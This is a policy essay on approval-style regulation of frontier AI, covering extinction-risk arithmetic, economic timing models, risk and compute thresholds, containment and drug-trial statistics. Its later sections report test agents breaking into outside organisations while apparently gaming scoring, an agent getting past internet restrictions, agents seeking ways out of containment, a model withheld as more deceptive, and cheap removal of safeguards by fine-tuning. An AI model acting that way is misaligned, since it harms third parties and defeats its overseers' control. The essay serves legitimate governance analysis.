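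An agency that approves 100 drugs can expect some of them to do harm and still do far more good than harm overall, because the other drugs go on helping people. An extinction would also end the benefits of every earlier approval. If each release of a model carries an independent 0.1% chance of extinction, the total risk over 100 releases is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100). Five developers who each released a model every two months would reach 100 releases in a little over three years. To keep the total risk to 1% over those 100 releases, the regulator would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.01%.

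Independence is a strong assumption. If models are all safe or all dangerous for the same reason, surviving the first release is good evidence that the rest are safe, and the total risk stays much closer to 0.1%. But developers keep making models more capable, and surviving a less capable model is weaker evidence that a more capable one is safe. A regulator could reasonably set a limit on the total risk and count the risk of each approval against it.

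### An illustrative example

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that releasing an AI system a year later would lead to 600,000 deaths that the system would have prevented. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it loses if it cut the chance that the system kills everyone by more than 600,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.007 percentage points.

If the system would prevent almost every death from the day of its release, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, since about 60 million people die each year. This assumption is extreme because even a perfect cure takes time to manufacture and distribute. For a 30-day review, both thresholds fall to about a twelfth, or 0.0006 and 0.06 percentage points.

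Whether a delay is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk, which depends only partly on how large the risk is. If a year of testing and repair would halve a 1% risk, waiting lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, which is easily enough to justify the delay in the first case but not quite enough in the second. If the risk is 10% and nobody knows how to reduce it, waiting a year gains nothing. The regulator then has to choose between accepting a 10% risk and refusing the system indefinitely, which is a much harder decision than whether to wait a year.

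Counting future people strengthens the case for delay. Most of them would still be born if the system arrived a year late, but extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Someone who counted 100 future people for every living one would divide the break-even point by about 100, so in the 60-million case it would fall from 0.7 percentage points to 0.007.

Large gains in lifespan have the opposite effect, though a smaller one than might be expected. If we count years of life instead of lives, and the people who die during a year would otherwise have lived about ten more years, saving 60 million of them gains 600 million years. An extinction would take about 40 years from everyone alive, or 328 billion in total, so the break-even point is about 0.2 points. If the system would let people live for centuries, those who die during the delay would lose centuries, but so would everyone else in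 an extinction. The break-even point therefore rises to about 0.7 points and goes no higher, though longer lives matter much more when the choice is between using the system now and never using it.

### What the formal models find

The economist Charles Jones studied roughly that choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the simpler of its two models, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer and carries a fixed chance of killing them all. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss is worth 12% of a year's consumption, more than the 10% gain, so people should never start using the AI. At 1%, the loss is only 6%, so they should start. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times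 what they consume in a year.

How soon people in the model should stop using AI depends on how much rich people gain from extra money, which economists describe with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, doubling your income halves the value of another dollar, and people should use AI for 40 years. They end up 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. When gamma is 2, doubling your income cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%.

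His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Gamma | Incomes grow 10% a year | The same, and lifespans double | Infinite wealth at once | The same, and lifespans double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
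| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because there is a limit to how much good money can do. The benefit of longer lives has no such limit in the model. Longer lives also complicate the usual view that caring about the future makes people more cautious. Giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 26.9% to 91% if lifespans double, because the model counts the extra years that all those generations would enjoy.

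None of these percentages can serve as a regulator's safety standard, because they rest on the assumption that AI will never be safer than it is now, whereas a regulator can wait for a better version. Jones acknowledges this and says his calculations apply once nobody can reduce the risk further. Tom Houlden extended the paper in 2024 to allow for pauses, and after correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he found that a pause is worthwhile under some assumptions. Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

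Other economists have looked at how quickly to adopt AI when people can learn about its dangers as they go. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) present a model in which society should introduce the technology gradually and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, though people normally cite rapid progress as a reason to hurry. Gans (2024) describes the motive for going slowly as precautionary, because waiting lets society become more confident that the technology will not do harm.

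This supports staged release for dangers that show up on a small scale, such as fraud or faulty medical advice. It helps much less if the fatal failure appears only once a system is powerful enough to cause extinction. Regulators then have to learn from tests and research rather than from use.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom persuaded many people to worry about extinction with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but he has since made the best-known argument against waiting long to launch superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This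 holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

Bostrom offers this life-expectancy standard as a first step. In a footnote he says that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96 people in every 100 would then raise average life expectancy, because the other four would live so long. Hardly anyone would approve that launch, so life expectancy can't be the only standard.

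Bostrom's later models calculate when to launch superintelligence, assuming that safety work reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is how fast the risk is falling. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%. Under this formula, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19% if safety work cuts it by 10% a year, or about 3% if the work halves it every year. Starting from a 20% risk, that means waiting about eight months in the first case and two and a half years in the second.

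The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by 40 years, but at that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year. By his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Using the real death rate of about 0.75% in the formula, with the same 10% rate of safety progress, lowers the launch point from 19% to about 6%. The result therefore depends heavily on a simplification, though 6% is still alarming.

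In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then pause for a few months or years, since researchers will learn most from the real system. In one model that includes safety tests, the best policy is close to approval regulation, with an early launch if the tests go well and a delay if they go badly. He thinks that rules allowing a launch only when a system has met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that sensible criteria would be hard to specify. He also warns that a temporary pause could become permanent.

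Some people who share Bostrom's older worries were hostile to the paper. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration Bostrom argues for "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in a LessWrong discussion thought the paper's arithmetic was correct but that the paper assumed away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that the interests of living people are one part of a complicated picture and deserve separate study. That is fair, but Bostrom leaves out the existence of all future generations, which is the main reason many people treat extinction as worse than other disasters.

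Minimising the risk of extinction doesn't justify waiting forever to launch AI, because humanity might die out from some other cause in the meantime. According to Bostrom's summary of *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by only as much as another year of exposure to other dangers would add. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, waiting is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. He also noted that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to accept even more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to developers.

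### Limits on risk in other industries

Regulators of some dangerous industries set a limit on risk and enforce it, rather than working out the best time to act. Under American aviation guidance, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies and governments develop similar limits.

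If the British limits applied to each person's chance of dying from AI, a yearly extinction risk above 0.01% would be unacceptable. This limit is far stricter than any in the economic models. Even the lowest cut-off in Jones's table, 1.9%, equals the risk a person at the nuclear limit would face over about 190 years.

There are arguments for both loosening and tightening the limit. Neighbours of a nuclear plant gain little from it that they could not get from another kind of power station, so they lose little under a strict limit. People would lose much more under a limit that delayed cures for common diseases. On the other hand, an accident at one plant would leave most of the country alive to respond. The same individual risk seems worse when it comes from a single event that could kill everybody. Regulators in other industries usually set a different permitted probability for each level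 of harm. A government could do the same, and permit a much lower probability of extinction than of an accident that killed a thousand people.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds, the kind that frontier developers already use in their safety policies. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it. It is easier to check than a probability, but it does not measure how much danger remains. They therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first and using it to choose the capability thresholds.

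Suppose a government allows a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that a model will help someone start a deadly pandemic. Suppose also that experts estimate ten groups a year would try, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding if a model could guide them through the laboratory work. The total risk is about 1% a year, or 100 times the limit. The capability threshold is then the ability to give that guidance, and a developer whose model reaches it needs safeguards that stop at least 99% of the attempts.

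Setting the limit before anyone has a model to sell makes it harder to declare the risk acceptable afterwards. A limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a case on their own, so for now they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and treat the risk limit as one consideration among several. They also think governments are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to define when severe risks would be intolerable, but the agreement let them choose the definition.

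### Whether the probabilities are worth anything

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go much further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that putting a probability on extinction makes speculation look like measurement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and old craters. Nobody has a record of comparable AI disasters or a theory that predicts them. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters can't build a track record on events that happen once or never. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to some threats, such as alien invasion.

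Estimates of the risk vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton's is 10 to 20%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimates about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI system, and thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Bates also argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. If there is an even chance that the true risk is 0.1% or 20%, the average is about 10%, which matches neither possibility. The average is still the right number for calculating expected deaths, but when the possibilities are this far apart, finding out which one is true may be worth much more than refining the average.

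Whether the disagreement matters depends on the decision. A researcher quoted in Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out what level of risk would change a particular choice. In the earlier illustrative example, suppose that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of the risk. If a year's delay would lead to 600,000 deaths, waiting is worthwhile at any starting risk above about 0.07%. Bates's and Hinton's estimates are both far above that, so they could agree to wait without settling their argument. If the delay would lead to 60 million deaths, the threshold rises to about 7%, and they would reach opposite conclusions.

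A government also cannot avoid the question by refusing to give a number, because any decision to approve or block a model implies a judgment about whether the risk is small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against policies that only make sense if one particular estimate is right. It does not show that the risk is low, but it is a good reason to prefer measures that would be useful across a wide range of estimates, such as better security or a short period of testing.

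An approval system turns a developer down when the evidence is unclear. If nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, no developer can prove that it is below 0.01%, and a regulator who took that standard literally would have to reject every model, including ordinary ones. The government could avoid this by applying the standard only to models with certain dangerous abilities, or by asking for specific evidence instead of an overall probability. Either choice would still involve a judgement about the risk, but people could check it more easily.

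### Planning for the worst case

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations under President Obama, has long warned against basing policy on the worst imaginable outcome. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks, so the principle forbids them all. A regulator who looked only at worst cases could not choose between approving and rejecting an AI system, because either decision could end in extinction. Rejection could do so if, for example, the system would have found a vaccine for an engineered disease.

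In practice the two stories may not be equally likely, and a regulator can ask for evidence of each. It can ask how the system would escape its developer's control and what the developer has done to prevent that. It can also ask whether there is a disease that only this system could stop, and whether a safer version would be ready in time. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to guard against the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities, the outcome would be truly catastrophic and the protection does not require giving up too much. A 30-day review of a frontier model would probably meet those conditions. A permanent ban would be harder to defend, because it might prevent cures that would save millions of people.

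His warning applies most to people who count very large numbers of future lives. If there are a million future people for every living one, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only about seven in a billion to break even in the 60-million case. No evidence could confirm or rule out such a small change. Supporters could then justify any delay with a barely possible story, and opponents could answer with another. A lower limit, like the British one for broadly acceptable risks, would let a regulator set such stories aside. Developers would still need some way to show that a real danger was below that limit.

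## Choosing which activities need permission

Once a government has decided how much risk to accept, it has to specify what developers need permission to do. The rule for drugs is fairly simple. A company needs permission to test a particular compound on people and, years later, to sell it. With AI, the product is harder to define, and some of the danger arises before anyone sells anything.

### What counts as one product

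A trained model is a large file of numbers, and changing some of them changes how the model behaves. Developers do this through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone else who has the file can do it too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes how researchers got past a model's safeguards with a few harmful examples, and puts the cost of removing safeguards at as little as $200.

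People can also make a model more dangerous without changing the numbers inside it. A customer might take a model that only answers questions and connect it to a browser, a payment account and a program that lets it work for hours by itself. Engineers call this surrounding software "scaffolding". Carpenter and Ezell point out that changing either the numbers or the scaffolding can alter the risk, so a regulator can't easily tell when a changed model has become a new product. Evidence is also harder to pool than for a drug, because regulators may learn little about one company's version of a model from a failure in another's.

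The FDA approves a drug for a stated disease and dose, but doctors may legally prescribe it for other diseases. To advertise a new use, the manufacturer has to file a supplement to its original application. For medical devices that contain AI, the agency can approve a plan of future changes together with the device, so the maker does not need separate approval for each planned update.

An AI regulator could copy that last idea by approving a model along with a list of tools and expected updates, and asking for a new review if the developer wanted to go beyond the list. This would work best for a model that stays on the developer's computers. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can make the people who copy them keep to the list. The regulator would then have to judge the most dangerous version that somebody could cheaply make, rather than the version the developer submitted.

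The European Union has tried to regulate changes to AI models according to their size. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original. This avoids much needless paperwork, because most small changes are harmless. But the change that matters most may be far below that threshold, such as a $200 modification to a model that cost $100 million to train, which uses about one part in 500,000 of the original budget.

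Regulators would also have to decide who should apply for permission. The company that builds a product on someone else's model often decides what the model can access and who may use it, but it may know much less about the model than its developer does. In *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein, an Oxford researcher, and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested splitting the review. They told Tech Policy Press that a central body would look at the underlying model, and existing regulators would approve particular applications of it. A hospital's diagnostic program would still go to the medical regulator. This seems sensible, though a general-purpose agent would not obviously belong to any existing regulator.

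### What should trigger a review

An agency could not review every AI model, so it needs a quick way to choose which ones to review. Lawmakers have mostly based this choice on the amount of computing used in training, sometimes together with the developer's size. AI companies' own policies rely more on capability thresholds, such as the "High" and "Critical" levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

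| Rule or policy | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Assess and reduce severe risks |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Report on new models and serious incidents; larger companies must also publish a safety policy |
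| OpenAI's own policy | A "High" or "Critical" ability | Put safeguards in place before release, and for "Critical" during development too |

None of these requires a government's approval, but an approval law would need a trigger of the same kind.

The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether it will cross the line. Large amounts of computing are also difficult to hide. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ of them. To finish in four months, a developer would need about 25,000 such chips, and a building and power supply large enough for them.

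But a computing threshold doesn't measure danger. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with about an eighth as many, and a fixed threshold would miss the second model. The same threshold would also catch more and more models that were no longer near the frontier, because developers keep training larger ones. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) put the growth in training computation at more than fourfold a year. Raising the threshold would reduce regulators' workload, but it would also miss more of the models that reach the same performance with less computing.

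Some improvements do not require further training. Salvador gives the example of "chain of thought", in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. This immediately made existing models better at many tasks, with no new training run to report.

A capability trigger comes closer to what people worry about. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it wanted mandatory national safety rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Later that year Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next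 piece of a text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece as if it were choosing evenly among four possibilities.

Perplexity would make a poor legal standard by itself, although it is a single number that improves fairly smoothly as models get larger. The result depends on which text the company uses and how its software splits that text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code.

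Even with a better measure, a capability trigger comes late, because nobody can test a model until it has been trained. The developer also usually runs the tests, and would have a reason not to look hard for an ability that would trigger regulation.

A size threshold, such as California's $500 million in revenue, mainly protects small firms from paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars within about a year without a product to sell. A test based on research spending, like the $1 billion alternative in the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill, would be more likely to cover such a company. Neither test would cover a small group that fine-tuned someone else's powerful model.

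These triggers work better together. A government could require developers to register any training run above a computing threshold, then use measured capability to decide which models need permission. It would also need the power to regulate a model below the threshold, as the European Commission can. Salvador would send smaller models to the regulator if they had an unusual design or could do something new.

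### Why drug regulators can wait until sale

Most of the compounds that drug companies test never reach a pharmacy. They end up on a shelf, and Carpenter and Ezell note that there is little risk of somebody seizing them for another use. An unsold drug harms almost nobody, so a regulator that controls sales controls most of the danger. The main exception is harm to people who take the drug in trials, which is why companies need permission to run trials.

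Trials can go badly wrong even with that permission. In March 2006 six healthy men at a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within hours the drug had set off a violent immune reaction, and the men's organs began to fail. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. The staff had dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all of them had received the drug before anyone realised the first was in trouble. The British government then set up an expert group, which recommended that risky first trials in humans leave enough time between volunteers to see how each one reacts.

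The TGN1412 trial was one of the worst failures in modern drug testing, and it injured six men. The drug could injure only people who were given it. The men had agreed to take part, even if they badly underestimated the risk. Waiting longer between one man's dose and the next man's might have limited the harm to one man.

An unreleased AI model is less well contained than an unsold drug. Someone who stole a drug sample would need a factory to do much with it, but a thief who copied a model's weights would need only enough computers to run the model. The Centre for Future Generations points to Meta's LLaMA, which the company shared with selected researchers in 2023 and which soon appeared online for anyone to download.

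Rejecting a model for release also does little to control what its developer does with it next. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without the user's permission. But the company hoped to train further models from the same base, according to the Wall Street Journal, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That may be reasonable if the faults came from training done after the base model was built.

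Developers also use unreleased models for their own work, including writing software and running experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access while it built better tests and monitoring. This is a good argument for trying a model on a small scale before releasing it. It is also a reason to treat internal use as an activity with its own risks, rather than something a company does while it waits for approval.

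### When tests reach outsiders

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and broke into its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. At least one of the models involved had not been released, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

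On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including one for internal use, had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That same month, an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions during a training task and reached a public chatbot. The OpenAI incident did far less harm than the Hugging Face attack, but it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls.

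Requiring approval only for release would not have prevented these incidents. It might have made them more common, because a regulator that wanted to know whether a model could break into computers would have to ask for tests like the ones that went wrong. The people affected had not volunteered, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose test it was in.

None of these incidents came close to threatening human survival, and they do not show that AI agents will try to take power. If METR is right about the Hugging Face attack, the agents were pursuing a much narrower goal. Sceptics can also point out that the companies found the problems and improved their controls, which is how engineers normally make a technology safer.

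People who worry about extinction would say that this depends on the failures staying small. The incidents do show that leading companies can lose control of a test without noticing for days, and a more capable model could do more damage before its release. OpenAI itself said in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. I doubt anyone who accepts that could defend a system that requires permission only from release onward, whatever they think about the chance of extinction.

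### Dangerous germs as a closer comparison

In some medical research, the danger exists before anyone sells a product. A laboratory that studies smallpox or Ebola could start an outbreak that harms people who have no connection to it. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school, died after catching smallpox from a virus that researchers kept in the same building. In 2004 researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS and passed it to others, one of whom died.

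Governments therefore regulate the work itself. Laboratories match their precautions to the germ, from ordinary benches at biosafety level 1 to sealed suits and filtered air at level 4. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it can possess certain dangerous agents and toxins, whether or not it plans to sell anything. It also needs specific approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making some of those germs resistant to the drugs that treat them.

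This is a better guide than drug approval to training and testing AI models, because the main concern is what might get out. It also suggests putting containment in place before starting the dangerous work. The Centre for Future Generations similarly compares building a dangerous model for safety research to "gain-of-function" experiments, in which scientists give a germ new abilities to study them.

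The comparison has a serious weakness. A scientist who orders a sample of Ebola knows what is in the tube and which precautions it calls for, whereas a developer who starts a training run has to guess what the finished model will be able to do. Some of the agents in the 2026 incidents also did something like looking for ways out of their containment, which germs don't do. An AI laboratory would need a wider margin of safety than a biological one, and has much less experience to base it on.

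### Moving permission earlier

*Safe before sale* covers much more than sale. It draws lessons from the FDA's whole process, including its early contact with companies and its access to their information. Stein and Dunlop compare clinical trials to "sandboxes", in which a regulator can study a model closely before release. Dunlop also suggests giving researchers early access, so that a developer can learn from real use without testing its model on the general public. They want oversight to start early mainly because risks can arise at any point between the first design and the final application.

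In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to release frontier models, and possibly to develop them. They worried that dangerous abilities might appear unexpectedly, that developers would struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities would spread quickly. The risks of unexpected abilities and rapid spread give a regulator reasons to act before release. But the paper presents licensing as one option among several, and a licence to develop as a bigger step than a licence to release.

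*Certified Safe* sets out the most detailed proposal for requiring permission before training. Salvador bases it mainly on how American regulators certify new types of aircraft. A developer that planned to use more than 10²⁶ operations would have to describe the model, its training data and its schedule, and show that its safety measures and data centres were good enough. It would also have to predict the model's capabilities at several points during training. The regulator would check the predictions and decide whether training could begin. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on what had to be shown before release and which experiments would show it.

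Suppose a developer predicts that its half-trained model will solve 40 to 50% of a set of hacking problems, and it solves 70%. The regulator could pause training until the developer had stronger security. A developer that predicted too high a score would have to pay for precautions it didn't need, so it would have a reason to predict honestly. This check would miss abilities nobody thought to predict, and Salvador admits that some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

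By September 2026 OpenAI was arguing for something similar inside companies. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, though the company admits it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers would review the documents, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody responded to a serious safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

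Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single layer of management held all the power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. But in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The company said it had introduced safety cases and now trained frontier models without live internet access.

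Those are roughly the stages at which a government might require permission. OpenAI, however, gives itself permission and can change the rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists promises to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before safeguards are in place. Anthropic made such a promise but weakened it in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

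A regulator can judge more at each later stage. Before training, it can inspect how secure the building is and how isolated the computers are, but it can only guess how the model will behave. Before internal use, it can test the model and ask which systems employees will connect it to. Before release, it can also look at what happened during internal use. It would make sense for permission to train to depend mostly on containment, as it does in a biological laboratory, and for the later permissions to depend more on the model.

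### Cost, secrecy and enforcement

Requiring permission before training could be expensive. If a developer owns $10 billion worth of chips that will be obsolete in four years, the chips lose about $200 million in value every month. A month's delay costs that much if the chips sit idle, and less if the developer can use them for customers or smaller experiments. A regulator could avoid most of the cost by reviewing the application while the developer prepares the training run. The companies' behaviour suggests that they can survive short delays. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic put off training new advanced models for six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident.

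Stein cites an estimate by the Future Society, a think tank, that complying with the EU's rules for the riskiest models would cost less than 2%. Those rules are less strict than the ones he and Dunlop propose, so the figure is only a rough guide. Requiring permission for every large run would also most burden researchers who need to try many ideas, most of which will fail. Granting a single permission for a series of similar runs would reduce that burden.

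Applying for permission also means handing over secrets. A drug company publishes its molecule when it applies for a patent, and the patent stops others from copying it. AI companies rely much more on secrecy, so a government file describing every frontier model would be very attractive to spies. Salvador notes that aviation regulators hold valuable aircraft designs without regularly losing them. This is mildly reassuring, but a stolen aircraft design is useful only to someone who can build aircraft.

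Enforcement is the hardest part. Doctors and insurers help enforce drug rules, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can see what it is training. The largest training runs need so much equipment that data centre owners could report them. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can be much smaller, and a developer could split one big run into several that each fall below the threshold. California's law addresses this by counting later training towards a model's total, but someone still has to check that total.

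Internal use is even easier to hide. A company could tell the regulator that a model was waiting for review while its engineers used it every day, and no customer could complain. Salvador lists covert internal use among the main ways a company might evade the system, and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors with access to the company's computer records could help too. Existing duties cover internal use only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. A developer that expects its next model to be most valuable for doing research may never need to release it, and a law that controls only sales would not require permission to use it internally.

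## Testing: what trials show for drugs and evaluations show for AI

A developer that applies for permission must give the regulator evidence that its model is safe. Drug companies get most of their evidence from randomised trials, in which people are chosen at random to take the drug. AI companies rely mainly on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A drug trial usually supports a firmer conclusion than an equally careful evaluation.

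### Why drug trials are convincing

In a trial of more than 16,000 American women, researchers randomly assigned each woman to take hormones or a dummy pill. The women on hormones had slightly more heart disease. Doctors had thought that hormone pills protected older women from heart disease, because women who took them had less of it, but those women also tended to be richer and healthier to begin with.

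Random assignment works because the two groups then differ only by luck and by the drug, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. The control group, the patients who don't get the drug, shows what would have happened without it. FDA's *Drug Study Designs* lists things that researchers could otherwise mistake for an effect of the drug, including natural changes in the disease, other treatments and observers' expectations.

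It also helps that harm to one patient, such as liver damage, doesn't affect the others. A trial of 3,000 patients therefore gives researchers 3,000 chances to see the harm.

Drug trials can also warn of some injuries that are too rare for them to measure. Most drugs that cause severe liver injury do so infrequently, according to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), so a trial may not include a single case. But blood tests can reveal milder damage that serves as a warning. When a drug harms liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, at least one patient in ten is likely to die or need a new liver. In trials of the diabetes drug troglitazone, 2 patients in about 2,500 had this warning sign, which implied a fatal or near-fatal injury in roughly one patient in 12,500. The FDA approved the drug in 1997, and its maker withdrew it in 2000 after dozens of patients had liver failure.

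### The rule of three

A drug can cause an injury that no patient in its trial suffered. If each patient has a probability p of suffering it, the probability that n patients all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the largest p at which a trial with no injuries would still happen at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

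Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who claimed their operations had no serious complications. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon had cut a major blood vessel. Some of the series were so small that the true rate of these outcomes could have been as high as 12%.

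| Patients, with no cases among them | Highest rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends giving a drug to 1,500 people before approval if it is meant for long-term use against a condition that isn't life-threatening. If none of them has a particular reaction, up to one user in 500 might still have it, which would be 20,000 people if ten million took the drug. Only 100 of the 1,500 need to take it for a full year, so the trial could miss a reaction that takes a year to appear and affects 3% of users. The agency accepts that some dangers will be found only after approval. It can ask for more patients when it has a specific worry. In 2016 it told the maker of the antibiotic solithromycin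 to study about 9,000, enough to rule out serious liver injury at a rate of 1 in 3,000.

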